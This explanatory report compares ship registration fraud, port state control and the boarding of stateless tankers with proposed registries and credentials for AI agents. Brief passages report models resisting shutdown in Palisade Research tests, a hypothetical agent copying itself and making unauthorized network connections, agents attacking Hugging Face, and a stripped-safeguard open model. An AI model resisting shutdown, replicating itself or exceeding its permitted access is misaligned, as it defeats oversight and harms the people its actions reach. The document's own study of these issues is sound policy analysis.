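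The states that didn't reply may have had no cases, not looked for any, or preferred not to discuss the subject. Scaling up the known cases to account for them would be wrong, since they may differ from the states that replied. But a country with no international registry may have no staff assigned to search for ships claiming its flag, and fraudsters have targeted such countries. Some of the recent increase may also come from better reporting, so the list is a poor guide to how fast fraud is growing.

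### The defences, and where they fail

The main defence against a change of identity is the IMO number, which the IMO introduced in 1987 and made compulsory for larger ships in 1996. It consists of the letters "IMO" and seven digits. A ship keeps its number through every change of name, owner and flag, and no other ship ever receives it. The number must appear permanently on the outside and inside of the ship, so that an inspector can compare the ship with its papers.

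Under the scheme, a rebuilt ship's number stays with the part of the hull around the machinery, so a tanker keeps its old number if a yard lengthens it by adding a new section.

Small ships don't always need an IMO number. Rules that the IMO (2025) adopted in December require one for passenger ships of at least 100 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, and for cargo ships of at least 300. Many fishing boats and smaller passenger ships can get one voluntarily. The numbering scheme excludes pleasure yachts, ships without engines and most wooden ships.

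A ship can have an IMO number without being validly registered. Any shipowner, operator or shipyard can request a number free of charge, and then has a month to inform the relevant government. If the government isn't told, it might discover a false claim only by searching the IMO's records. Under the 2025 rules, flag states should review those records periodically and report any inconsistencies.

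The IMO also issues numbers to shipping companies, and has issued some of these by mistake. According to Lloyd's List, Georgia found that companies connected with ten tankers in the sanctioned oil trade had falsely claimed to be registered in Georgia and had received genuine numbers. Georgia and the United Arab Emirates asked the IMO to define what checks applicants for company numbers should have to pass.

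Larger ships on international voyages also carry a continuous synopsis record, a file in which each flag state enters the ship's names, owners and registrations. A gap or an unlikely flag in the file can alert an inspector. But a fake registry can add a page to the file as easily as print a certificate, so the inspector may have to ask the last genuine flag state what happened to the ship.

The IMO's public database, the Global Integrated Shipping Information System (GISIS), holds the numbers and the details that go with them. It gives each ship's status as "in service" or "not in service" and lists ships whose registration a government has declared fraudulent. A search by anyone dealing with the false *Bow Clipper* should have exposed it, provided that someone had recorded the scrapping. The "false flag" label changes when the ship registers under a new flag, so a charterer who looked the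 next day might see only the new flag and miss a history that should have prompted more questions.

Since 2019 GISIS has also had a directory of official registries, which is the most direct defence against an invented one. A shipowner could use it to find out whom Malawi has authorised. It works less well when the owner wants a false certificate, because then the bank, insurer or port has to check the directory instead.

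In April 2026 the IMO approved its non-binding *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* to help flag states run their registries and recognise false documents. The guidelines cover checks on ownership, insurance, registry documents and approval by a classification society, according to *IMO LEG 114* (2026) by BIMCO, an association of shipping companies. They should help an honest registrar spot a ship with forged papers, but the operator of a fake registry has no reason to follow them.

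Ship & Bunker reports that companies selling fuel to ships can no longer rely on a certificate of registry when they check for sanctions. If they supply a sanctioned ship, governments may sanction them too. Officials sometimes have to board a ship to find out whether its registration is genuine, as an EU naval force did in December 2026 with the tanker *Soufia 1*, which turned out to have no nationality.

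### Thin and thick identity

An inspector who has doubts about a ship can measure its hull. Arbel and colleagues begin with a story in which investigators have nothing similar to examine for AI agents. In 2030, a homeowner lets an agent speed up the household's internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and calls in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The agents' records show that one calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved a connection, but nobody admits to running it, and several of the other agents no longer exist.

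The name in those records is a kind of false flag. It suggests that Anthropic's model was involved, but any agent could have used the name, and even a real Claude agent might have been working for anyone. The records don't connect the agent's act to a responsible human. Arbel and colleagues call that connection "thin" identity and compare it to the checks that banks make on new customers, which tie each account to a known person.

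"Thick" identity distinguishes one agent from another. Arbel and colleagues identify a single agent by its stable and coherent set of goals. Fifty copies of a model that work towards the same end might therefore count as one agent, while two copies with conflicting goals would count as two.

They illustrate why this matters with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one won't work either, because the other can carry on. The law would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

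AI agents are hard to tell apart in this way. An agent can exist for a few seconds or for years. Its principal can replace its model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original is left. Two agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals, and nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its internal workings.

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would interfere with an attempt to shut them down. Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. It might also mean only that models respond more dramatically when the prompt is more dramatic.

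A register probably doesn't have to settle what an agent is. The IMO avoided a similar puzzle about rebuilt ships by attaching the number to one chosen part of the hull. An agent registrar could attach its number to a cryptographic key that the principal controls, and require the principal to report any change of model. That would provide thin identity and a workable substitute for thick identity. The registrar could suspend everything operating under the key without first deciding how many agents that included.

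Suspension on this basis would sometimes affect harmless copies as well as the harmful one. It would also fail to deter an agent if copies under a different principal's key shared its goals, as with the second pair of twins. For those cases the law would need something closer to the thick identity that Arbel and colleagues want.

### Which credentials would stop which fraud?

A digital credential relies on a pair of linked keys, one secret and one public. Suppose a bank wants to check that an agent is registered. The registrar has already checked the principal and signed a digital statement linking the agent's public key to the agent's entry in the register. The bank verifies the registrar's signature, then sends the agent a random number. The agent signs the number with its secret key, and the bank checks that signature with the public key.

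An ordinary software credential's secret key is stored as data, so a thief who gets into the computer can copy it. A hardware-bound key stays inside a chip that signs messages without releasing the key. In a live status check, the bank asks the registrar at the moment of the transaction whether the entry is still valid.

The table rates how well these tools would work against the agent equivalents of the four maritime frauds. The equivalents and the ratings are inferences from how the tools work.

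| Maritime fraud | Equivalent for an AI agent | Software credential | Hardware-bound key | Live status check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged certificate | A forged credential from a real registrar | Stops it, unless a thief has the registrar's own secret key | Adds little | Stops it if the registrar has no matching entry |
| Invented registry | A credential from a registrar that nobody authorised | Works only with a list of genuine registrars | Works only with such a list | Works only with such a list |
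| Scrapped ship's identity | Use of a retired agent's credential | Weak, because a thief can copy the key | Strong while the device is secure | Strong once the registrar has closed the entry |
| False signals | False reports of what an agent is doing or where it runs | Identifies the sender but can't confirm the report | May confirm which device and software are in use | No help |

Agents' registrations could be harder to forge than ships' paper certificates, which a good printer can imitate. They could carry digital signatures, and a sound digital signature can't in practice be forged without the secret key. Most remaining frauds would involve getting a genuine signature from the wrong registrar, using someone else's key, or lying to a registrar who then signs the false information.

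An invented registrar could sign technically perfect credentials, and its server would confirm them all as valid. Gatekeepers would need a list of registrars to trust, much as web browsers have lists of the organisations that may vouch for websites. Such a list is easier to draw up for shipping, because only states can grant nationality and there are fewer than 200 of them. Anyone could set up a registry for agents, so somebody would have to decide which registries belonged on the list. Kyrgyzstan's experience suggests that the list should also include names that no registrar is yet entitled to use.

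The *Bow Clipper* fraud would be easier to prevent if registrars kept their records up to date. When a principal retired an agent, the registrar could close the entry, reject further use of the key and never reissue the identifier. It would have to keep the old entry on file, since a victim might discover months later that the agent had caused harm. Principals would have to report retirements, and many might forget to do so for agents they no longer used.

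Theft of an active agent's credential is harder to notice. If two ships broadcast the same IMO number from different oceans, at least one broadcast must be false. But an agent can legitimately work in many places at once, so the same credential appearing at two banks doesn't prove theft. The system of limited permissions that Arbel and colleagues describe could help, because each copy would get its own token, and the same token in two places would again be suspicious. The principal's main agent could cancel one token without disturbing the others, and investigators could trace each act back through the tokens to the principal.

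A stolen key could leave its owner in a worse position than Odfjell. If the false *Bow Clipper* had spilled oil, Odfjell could have shown that its own ship had already been scrapped. An A-corp, the company for agents that Arbel and colleagues propose, could not disown an act that carried its certificate by arguing that the agent had exceeded its authority. That rule simplifies dealings for suppliers, but a company whose key had been copied by a thief would need some way to get out of the thief's contracts. Hardware-bound keys would make such thefts rarer, but they wouldn't stop an intruder who took control of the agent itself, because the chip would sign whatever the agent sent it.

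How often gatekeepers check also matters. Suppose a thief uses a stolen credential to make 20 payments a minute, and banks accept a credential until it expires, even if the registrar has cancelled it. If the credential lasts a day, the thief could make up to 28,800 payments after cancellation. If it lasts an hour, the thief could make up to 1,200, and if it lasts five minutes, 100. Checking the registry before every payment would prevent any payments after cancellation, but not those made before it. If the owner took two hours to notice the theft, the thief would already have made 2,400 payments.

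Live checks have drawbacks too. The registrar could learn which businesses every agent dealt with, which the pseudonymous identifiers in the workshop design are supposed to prevent. A failure at the registry could also stop honest agents from trading. A bank might reasonably accept short-lived credentials for small purchases but require a live check for large transfers.

None of these tools would have prevented the mistake over the companies that claimed to be Georgian, because their numbers were genuine but the information behind them was false. An agent registrar could make the same mistake if a principal sent it another company's documents. Before issuing a credential, the registrar could ask the relevant company register to confirm the entry the principal claimed, and contact the company at the address on that register instead of the one on the application. A real company that had never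 heard of the agent could then object.

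## Who enforces the rules when the registrar does not?

A careful registrar can reject false documents, but careless registrars accept them and fake registries issue them. States and businesses can still enforce shipping's rules without the flag state's help. States inspect foreign ships that enter their ports, and insurers, lenders and other businesses refuse to deal with ships they don't trust. Both kinds of enforcement have counterparts among the gatekeepers that AI agents depend on.

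### Inspection in port

Two tanker wrecks gave coastal states good reason to doubt that flag states would protect them. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, which flew the Liberian flag, struck rocks off Cornwall. In March 1978 another Liberian tanker, the *Amoco Cadiz*, ran aground off Brittany after its steering gear failed, and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, a German guide to port inspection, also blames poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and weak safety management. A flag state is supposed to supervise all three areas.

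Several European countries had just agreed in The Hague to inspect living and working conditions on visiting ships. Public anger over the *Amoco Cadiz* led them to write a new agreement that also covered safety and pollution, according to a history by the Paris MoU. Fourteen countries signed it in Paris in January 1982. It now has 27 members across Europe and Canada, not counting Russia, whose membership has been suspended since 2022.

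The Paris MoU (2026) describes port state control as a way to enforce international rules when a ship's owner and flag state have failed to do so. A port is part of the port state's territory, so the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas does not prevent the port state from enforcing the rules there.

If each country inspected ships on its own, shipowners might divert to a nearby port with laxer inspections. The preamble to the *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (Centre for International Law, 2019) includes "the need to avoid distorting competition between ports". Members therefore apply common rules and share a database, so a detention in Rotterdam affects how inspectors treat the ship in Lisbon. *Regional Memoranda of Understanding*, from the European Maritime Safety Agency, lists eight similar agreements in other regions. The United States has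 its own inspection system.

### Choosing and detaining ships

Inspectors can't board every ship, so the Paris MoU's system gives each one a risk profile and recalculates it daily. The profile depends on the ship's type, age and flag, the records of the company that manages it and the classification society that certified it, and its faults and detentions over the previous 36 months. According to *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2025* (2025), official British guidance on the scheme, a high-risk ship is due for inspection six months after its last inspection, a standard-risk ship after 12 months and a low-risk ship after 36.

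An inspector first checks the certificates and tours the ship, including the bridge, engine room and crew quarters. If there is evidence of a serious problem, the inspector carries out a more detailed inspection. High-risk ships get an expanded inspection, as do all tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old. Ships due for an expanded inspection must stay in port until it ends.

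If the inspector finds a clear hazard to safety, health or the environment, the port state detains the ship until the owner removes the hazard. It may instead let the ship go to a repair yard under conditions. The owner has to pay the inspection costs, or guarantee payment, before the ship can leave. The owner can appeal, but the ship stays detained during the appeal, and an owner who claims the delay was unjustified must prove it.

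Members of the agreement carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They found faults in 60 per cent of these inspections and detained the ship in 688, or 4.18 per cent. The detention rate was 3.81 per cent in 2023, and the report found no particular type of fault that explained the rise.

### How a flag gets on the Black List

The Paris MoU puts flags on a White, Grey or Black List according to three years of inspections. A simple percentage would be unfair to small fleets, since one or two bad ships could ruin a flag's score. The method therefore calculates how many detentions a flag could plausibly have if its true detention rate were 7 per cent. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) sets out the limit, which in full is:

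limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections, p is the 7 per cent yardstick, and z is 1.645, which corresponds to 95 per cent certainty. The 0.5 corrects for detentions coming in whole numbers.

Ships under the flag of Comoros had 254 inspections from 2023 to 2025. At the 7 per cent rate, about 17.78 of these would have ended in detention. The square root of 17.78 × 0.93 is about 4.07, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives 6.69. The limit is therefore 17.78 + 0.5 + 6.69, which rounds to 25. Comoros had 59 detentions, so it is on the Black List.

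The Paris MoU measures how far a flag is over the limit by raising the yardstick three percentage points at a time and recalculating the limit. At 16 per cent the limit for Comoros would be about 51, still below its 59 detentions. At 19 per cent it would be 59.05, just above them. That gives Comoros an "excess factor" of 4.99, worse than every flag except Tanzania and Cameroon. Any score of 4 or more means very high risk.

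The allowance for small numbers can put a flag with a higher detention rate on a better list. Tunisia had five detentions in 31 inspections, a rate of 16 per cent, and is on the Grey List. Palau's rate was lower, at just under 12 per cent, but it is on the Black List because its 517 inspections make bad luck an unlikely explanation. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections don't appear on any of the lists.

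The standard for the White List is also generous. Panama is on the list with a rate of 5.9 per cent, well above the recent average of about 4 per cent. Liberia and the Marshall Islands are on it too, with lower rates. The lists are better at identifying very bad flags than at telling good ones from average ones.

Gatekeepers could rank agent registrars by the same method, using the number of each registrar's agents they audited and the number with serious violations. They would need to choose some of the agents at random. If they audited only agents that had drawn complaints, a registrar would look better than it was if its agents' victims seldom complained.

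### Losing access to every port

A ship that inspectors keep detaining can lose access to every port in the region. Under the memorandum's 2019 text, a ship with a Grey List flag loses access after more than two detentions in 24 months, and one with a Black List flag after more than two in 36 months. The first refusal lasts at least three months and the second at least 12. A third is permanent unless the ship has a better flag, recognised certificates and a manager with a good record, and even then it lasts at least 24 months.

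Under the British guidance, a new flag or owner doesn't change the terms of a refusal. A tanker therefore can't escape a refusal by changing flags, although it can escape deregistration that way. Gatekeepers could similarly make a refusal follow an agent's principal.

Members refused access to 19 ships in 2025. Of the 45 refusals over three years, 33 followed repeated detentions, 11 involved ships that never went to the repair yard where inspectors had sent them, and one involved a ship that had left port despite a detention order.

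### Why staying out of a treaty brings no advantage

Treaties normally bind only the states that join them. A flag state could therefore stay out of a safety treaty and offer shipowners lower costs. Port states prevent this with a rule that ships from non-member states get "no more favourable treatment" than ships from member states.

Such a ship may lack the certificates that usually serve as initial evidence of its condition, so it gets a more detailed inspection. The inspector can take other documents into account, but the ship, its equipment and its crew must meet the aims of the treaty. If they don't, the port state restricts the ship until it reaches a comparable level of safety. Shipowners therefore have to meet the standard to use the port, even though their flag state hasn't accepted any new obligation.

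The rule would suit agents from countries that have no register. A bank could ask for equivalent proof of who the principal is and who can suspend the agent, and refuse large transfers without it. Arbel and colleagues expect something similar between countries. They suggest states recognise each other's registrations that meet minimum standards, and think a few large markets acting alone would give other countries a strong reason to follow.

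### Does inspection make ships safer?

Inspectors choose risky ships to inspect, so simply comparing the accident rates of inspected and uninspected ships could make inspection look harmful. Researchers have to adjust for age, type, flag and other differences, and they can't be sure they've adjusted for everything.

*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, by Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, uses Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 to follow individual ships from one inspection to the next. In 874 repeat inspections, the number of reported faults was 63 per cent lower than at the previous inspection. Owners evidently repaired many of the faults inspectors found. But fewer faults don't necessarily mean fewer accidents, especially if owners learn which items inspectors tend to check.

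*Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (2007) combined 183,819 inspections from several regions with six years of accident records from three sources, and used logistic regression to estimate how inspections changed the probability of an accident. It could measure an effect on very serious accidents, but not on less serious ones. This may be because minor accidents often result from a moment's inattention, which an inspection weeks earlier would do little to prevent.

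*Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* puts the average benefit of a port state inspection at about $70,000 to $190,000. It used data on more than half a million ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007, and on inspections by American and Australian authorities and three private schemes, to estimate how much longer inspected ships survived without a total loss. The average benefit probably depends heavily on a small number of avoided disasters.

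The evidence on how well inspectors choose ships is less favourable. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, reports that more than 70 per cent of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had an inspection that year. This figure is hard to interpret alone, since a low-risk ship may go three years between inspections. But the researchers also found that inspectors could nearly halve the number of risky ships they miss by using a model that relies less on past detentions and more on what ships in serious incidents have in common.

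In *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the Tokyo MoU, which covers much of Asia and the Pacific, treats the correlation between a falling accident rate and its detention rate as proof that its inspections work. Ships and navigation equipment also improved over the years, so the correlation is only weak evidence of this. The more careful studies make it likely that inspection prevents some of the worst accidents, but how many is uncertain.

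### Surveyors, insurers, lenders and fuel suppliers

Classification societies survey a ship's hull and machinery during construction and at intervals afterwards. Many flag states also delegate their own safety surveys to these societies. If a society withdraws its approval, the ship may lose its insurance and its customers. But the shipowner pays for the survey and can look for a more lenient society, much as it can look for a more lenient flag.

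The Paris MoU counters this by publishing the societies' records. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors held the Norwegian society DNV responsible for faults in 26 detentions, out of 18,350 inspections of ships it had certified. For the small societies the report groups as "Other", the figure was 35 out of 342. A ship with a certificate from a poorly performing society also gets a worse risk profile, so a cheap survey can lead to more inspections.

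Most large ships get their liability insurance from mutual associations of shipowners, known as P&I clubs. The members pay for one another's accidents and so have reason to keep bad ships out. An international treaty requires tankers carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo to have insurance against pollution claims, and the Paris memorandum includes that treaty among the rules its members enforce. A tanker owner who would otherwise sail without this insurance therefore has to buy it to use their ports.

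Banks that lend against a ship usually require the owner to keep it insured and in class, and to ask permission before changing its flag. They have no such influence over an owner who bought an old tanker with cash. Fuel suppliers, which risk sanctions themselves, can refuse to serve a suspect ship. Companies that hire ships may pay a specialist, such as RightShip, to vet a ship first. RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg* attributes many port inspection findings to known faults that keep recurring, which suggests that a careful customer could often spot trouble before an inspector did.

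### Tankers that stay away

This enforcement works best on ships whose owners want to use strict ports and buy from respectable companies. A shadow-fleet tanker can load in a country that welcomes it and unload in another, passing through European waters on the way. The Paris MoU warns that ships operating outside legitimate oversight may do this and so fall outside its inspection system.

Its own figures are consistent with the warning. Ships under Gabon's flag, which many shadow-fleet tankers had adopted, had only two inspections in the region in 2025. Ordinary oil tankers had a detention rate of 2.7 per cent, well below the average for all ships. That might be because oil companies vet the tankers they hire, or because the worst tankers never call at the region's ports.

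A tanker can also avoid port by pumping its oil to another ship at sea. The second ship, which may have a clean record, then takes the oil to a refinery. Inspectors at the refinery's port may find nothing wrong with that ship. An unregistered agent could similarly pass its orders through a registered one.

Insurance is similarly easy to fake. An obscure insurer can issue a certificate that looks acceptable, and a coastal state may discover only after a spill that the insurer has no money to pay for the damage. Marine Link's *Port State Control News* (2026) reports that the Paris MoU's committee discussed deceptive practices of this general kind in Glasgow in May 2026. But better checks in port won't catch a ship that stays at sea. Stopping it means boarding it, which the law allows only in limited circumstances.

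Refusing to insure sanctioned tankers is meant to stop their trade, but it can also make that trade more dangerous. When a good insurer drops a tanker, it stops asking about the tanker's maintenance, and the owner may keep sailing with a worse insurer and fewer inspections.

### Making businesses check an agent's registration

Hadfield's "off-switch" for agents relies on the businesses that deal with them. Employers can already face penalties for failing to check that a worker may legally work in the country, and banks for failing to check that a business is registered. Hadfield would put a similar duty on commercial buyers of AI models and on anyone who transacts with an agent.

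This would spare the government from having to find every unregistered agent itself, because the agents' customers and suppliers would do much of the checking. It would also reach foreign companies, which would need to register to sell in the country. Hadfield describes the penalties in more detail for models than for agents, and suggests that software might have to check a model's registration each time a business uses the model.

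Arbel and colleagues explain why businesses wouldn't check enough voluntarily. Some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle an agent is driving, never chose to deal with the agent. Some agents will present false credentials. Some businesses, such as sellers of illegal goods, want anonymity too. Others would prefer not to know, because checking costs money and loses customers, and a business that never asked can claim ignorance.

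Arbel and colleagues would require agents that take economically significant actions to be registered through an A-corp, and would require businesses and platforms to verify the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. An unregistered agent could lose access to the legitimate financial system, and anyone who presented a false credential could face criminal penalties. They also describe a lighter version that would apply only in areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

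People buying things for themselves would face no new checks. That is reasonable, but an agent could avoid the checks by pretending to be a person. If it logs in to a shop with its principal's password and pays with the principal's card, the shop may have no reason to ask for a credential. A duty that applied only when the shop knew it was dealing with an agent would again reward shops for not finding out. The law could instead punish principals whose agents hide what they are, and require shops to check when there are obvious signs of an agent, such as hundreds of orders a minute.

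### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a café's agent orders $900 of coffee from a wholesaler. In the kind of registry that Arbel and colleagues propose, the agent's entry could include public limits on what it may do. Under its entry, this agent may spend up to $1,000 per order on food and drink until the end of the year.

1. The agent sends the wholesaler its order and its credential.
2. The wholesaler's software confirms that a trusted registrar issued the credential and that the agent controls the matching key.
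3. The software asks the registry whether the agent's entry is still active.
4. It compares the order with the agent's limits. The coffee passes. An order for $1,200 of coffee would fail, as would an order for a laptop.
5. The payment company checks the registry again before it moves the money.
6. The wholesaler sends the coffee and keeps a record of the checks in case of a dispute.

Arbel and colleagues expect each check to take between 100 and 300 milliseconds. Web browsers already verify websites' certificates in a similar way billions of times a day, so the volume shouldn't be a problem.

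Suppose the registrar suspends the agent overnight. The next morning's order fails at the third step, as would the agent's order to any other supplier that makes the same check. Nobody has to find the server or persuade the principal to turn the agent off. A wholesaler that skipped the check and accepted the order could be fined or share the blame for any harm.

The law would also have to determine what happens to yesterday's order. If suspension cancelled it, the wholesaler could lose $900 of coffee despite having checked everything. It would be fairer to let suppliers complete orders they accepted before the suspension, unless doing so would cause the harm the registrar was trying to stop.

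### Which gatekeepers matter most?

The café's agent needs other businesses besides the wholesaler. The table compares five other kinds of gatekeeper. The comparison is inferred from how these businesses normally work.

| Gatekeeper | What a refusal stops | What the business usually knows | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Holding and transferring money | Who owns the account, but not always whether a person or an agent gave the instruction | The principal's own account, or cryptocurrency |
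| Payment network | Card payments to many sellers at once | The amount, time and recipient of each payment | Bank transfers, cryptocurrency or free services |
| Cloud host | Running on rented computers | Who pays and how much computing power they use | Another host, or the principal's own computers |
| Model provider | Using that company's AI models | The agent's requests and the model's answers | Another provider, or an open-weight model |
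| Website | Acting on that site | What the agent does there | A new account, or posing as a person |

Payment networks look like the best place to stop a fraudulent buyer. A few companies handle payments for very many sellers, so one refusal has a wide effect. Small shops could leave most of the checking to these networks. Banks are slower but know more about the principal, because the law already makes them identify their customers.

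Neither would do much about an agent that breaks into computers, since it may not need to buy anything. A cloud host or model provider could stop the agent from running, which goes further than Hadfield's switch. A model provider may also notice an attack while the agent is still planning it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test at OpenAI, so the model provider would have been checking on itself. An independent cloud host, if there had been one, would have been a better safeguard.

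A single website is the weakest gatekeeper, because it controls only its own pages. Websites may still be the first to notice misconduct and could report it to the registrar. In port inspection, harbour pilots must similarly report ships that look unsafe, even though they have no power to detain them.

### Wrongful refusal

Even accurate checks would refuse many honest agents. In a hypothetical example, suspended agents place 100 of every million orders. The checks stop 99 of these, but software faults and out-of-date records cause them to refuse one in every thousand valid orders too. They therefore wrongly refuse about 1,000 valid orders, or roughly ten for each order they correctly stop.

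The response to a failed check should depend on the consequences of delay. A café can probably cope with late coffee, but a hospital whose agent is ordering blood might not be able to wait. A shop could ask the principal to confirm the order, a bank could hold a large transfer for an hour, and a hospital supplier could send urgent goods first and investigate later.

Under port state control, the inspector gives the master a written report of the faults, and the port state immediately notifies the flag state of any detention. A gatekeeper could likewise tell the principal why it had refused an agent and send the same information to the registrar. Port states also lengthen a ship's exclusion in steps, from three months to permanent, whereas a registrar that could only revoke an entry might hesitate to act on a minor violation.

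The burden of proof should probably be different for agents than for ships. A shipowner can reasonably be expected to show that a detention was wrong, because the owner has the ship and its records. A principal may have no way to examine the registry's logs or the bank's software. If the principal can show that the agent's entry was active, the gatekeeper should have to explain the refusal.

The cost would also fall unevenly. A large platform can build the checks once and spread the expense over millions of orders, while a small wholesaler would have to buy the service. If a missed check made the wholesaler liable for everything an agent did, it might refuse all agents. Arbel and colleagues' lighter version would reduce this risk, as would a rule protecting any business that had made a proper check.

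### The power of large platforms

Under the Paris memorandum, inspectors must not have a commercial interest in the port or the ships they inspect, or work for classification societies. They must also treat ships alike regardless of flag, though a flag's record affects how often they inspect. The companies best placed to check agents would fail the rule on commercial interests, because a shopping platform may sell its own agent, and a cloud host may compete with a developer that rents its computers.

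Warner's proposed access rules would make it harder for such a company to shut out a rival's agents. But a duty to admit agents can conflict with a duty to refuse dangerous ones, and a platform that can be penalized under either needs to know which takes priority. The simplest arrangement would let the platform suspend an agent immediately if it gave its reasons, and require it to restore access unless the registrar or an independent reviewer upheld the suspension within a fixed time.

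Publishing the method would also help. Comoros can repeat the calculation that put it on the Black List and see how many fewer detentions it needs to get off it. Principals usually can't check a platform's private risk score this way. A platform may need to keep some fraud signals secret, since criminals would use them, but it could publish its refusal rates for each registrar's agents and for its own agents.

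### Agents that need fewer gatekeepers

A principal can download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, and run it on a home computer. The agent then needs neither a model provider nor a cloud host. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that uses a downloaded model only for its own work should have to check the model's registration. Hadfield's reason is that open models were well below the size at which registration would begin. That reason is weaker now that open models have become much more capable.

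Developers could train models to present credentials without being asked. Arbel and colleagues doubt this would be enough, and point to a version of an OpenAI open-weight model that users had stripped of most of its safeguards. A principal who wanted an anonymous agent could presumably remove this behaviour too.

Cryptocurrency would let the same agent hold money without a bank and pay anyone who accepted the currency, including other agents. Some control would remain when the agent, or whoever it paid, exchanged cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because many exchanges have to identify their customers. The companies that issue some digital currencies can also freeze coins in a particular account. Neither measure would stop payments between parties who used a currency that nobody could freeze and did not exchange it for ordinary money.

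An agent running on its principal's computers would need to rent more computing power to run more copies than those computers can handle. Arbel and colleagues think sellers would prefer to deal with a registered A-corp, because they could enforce the contract in court, and that an unregistered agent would struggle to buy what it needed. That is plausible for a long contract on credit, but a seller paid in advance has much less to lose and would have little reason to turn the agent away unless the law punished it for failing to check registration.

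## What may other states do to a ship without nationality?

Port inspectors can't reach a tanker that stays at sea, and a valid flag protects it there from almost every navy except its flag state's. A stateless vessel has no such protection. Lawyers agree that a foreign warship may stop one and check its papers, but they disagree about whether the warship's government may then keep the ship or prosecute its crew. The answer matters in practice because European and American forces boarded suspect tankers in 2026.

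### How a ship becomes stateless

Some vessels have no nationality because nobody registered them. Most of these are small, such as the speedboats that carry cocaine through the Caribbean. But an unregistered boat isn't always stateless. Each state decides which ships may fly its flag, and some states, including Britain, give their nationality to certain small boats because of who owns them.

A larger ship may become stateless when a registry removes it and the owner has no new flag ready. Morgan (2026) reports in *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement* that Cameroon removed the tanker *Smyrtos* and about 35 other ships from its register in June 2026, under diplomatic pressure from Europe. The *Smyrtos* had loaded crude oil at the Russian port of Ust-Luga on 4 June, so it may have lost its nationality during a voyage, and it isn't clear whether the owner knew.

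A ship that sails under a false flag is also stateless. In June 2026 US forces boarded the *Davina*, a tanker carrying Iranian oil, in the Indian Ocean. The ship was falsely claiming registration in Curaçao and had earlier falsely claimed Palau's flag, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Forces Board Sanctioned Stateless Tanker Carrying Iranian Oil*.

Article 92(2) of UNCLOS also allows, but doesn't require, other states to treat a ship as stateless if it uses two or more flags "according to convenience". The rule is aimed at a master who shows different flags to different navies. It doesn't clearly cover an owner who flag-hops by properly leaving one register before joining another. Kyiv Independent's *European coastal countries warn Russia's shadow fleet, step up maritime safety* reports that in January 2026 fourteen European countries warned that they might apply the rule to ships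 in the Baltic and North Seas.

It is harder to say whether a stateless ship can avoid boarding by gaining a flag during a chase. US forces were pursuing the tanker *Bella 1* in the North Atlantic, and regarded it as stateless because it had used a false flag, when Russia gave it a Russian flag and the new name *Marinera*. US forces seized it anyway in January 2026. Article 92(1) of UNCLOS forbids a ship to change flags during a voyage unless its ownership or registry really changes. Russia could argue that the registry had changed, or that a stateless ship has no flag to change. The United States would answer that a ship shouldn't be able to escape a lawful boarding this way. UNCLOS doesn't settle the point, but the American answer seems more sensible, because otherwise a friendly registrar could defeat the right of visit just by registering the ship.

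### The right of visit

A warship may not normally board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas. Article 110 allows it to do so when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or certain unauthorised broadcasts, or that it has no nationality. The same applies to a ship that flies a foreign flag, or refuses to show one, but really has the same nationality as the warship. Military aircraft and clearly marked government ships authorised for the purpose have the same power.

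Article 58 extends the right to exclusive economic zones, which can reach 200 nautical miles from a coast. The right doesn't apply in territorial waters, normally the first 12 miles, where the coastal state has its own powers.

A navy that suspects a ship of flying a false flag relies on the ground of lack of nationality, because a ship whose only flag is false has no nationality. Neither false flags nor sanctions are a separate item on the list. EU forces boarded the sanctioned tanker *South Star* in the Mediterranean in July 2026 to verify its nationality, not merely because the EU had sanctioned it, as Schuler (2026) explains in *EU Naval Force Boards Sanctioned Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*.

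The boarding of the *Soufia 1* shows the procedure. Operation ATALANTA, an EU naval mission that mainly fights piracy off the Horn of Africa, boarded the tanker in the Arabian Sea on 1 December 2026 (gCaptain, *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding*, 2026).

1. The mission gathered intelligence from maritime authorities and the shipping industry until it had reasonable grounds to suspect that the tanker had no nationality. Commercial databases still listed it under the flag of Mozambique, according to Schuler (2026), in *EU Takes Russian Shadow Fleet Crackdown to Indian Ocean*.
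2. The Spanish frigate *Santa María* sent a boarding team, with a helicopter in support. The master cooperated.
3. The team examined and photographed the registration documents.
4. After further consultations, the mission confirmed that the ship had no valid flag.

If doubt remains after the officers check a ship's papers, Article 110 lets them examine the ship further, "with all possible consideration". The article provides for no step after that. The *Soufia 1*, which had 24 crew and no cargo, continued its voyage.

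If a ship is boarded on a suspicion that proves unfounded, and it did nothing to justify that suspicion, it is entitled to compensation for any loss or damage. Suppose a tanker earns $50,000 a day and a navy delays it for two days before confirming that its papers are valid. The owner could claim $100,000, plus the cost of anything the boarding team broke. If the tanker had been broadcasting another ship's identity, the owner would probably get nothing, because the tanker's own conduct had aroused the suspicion.

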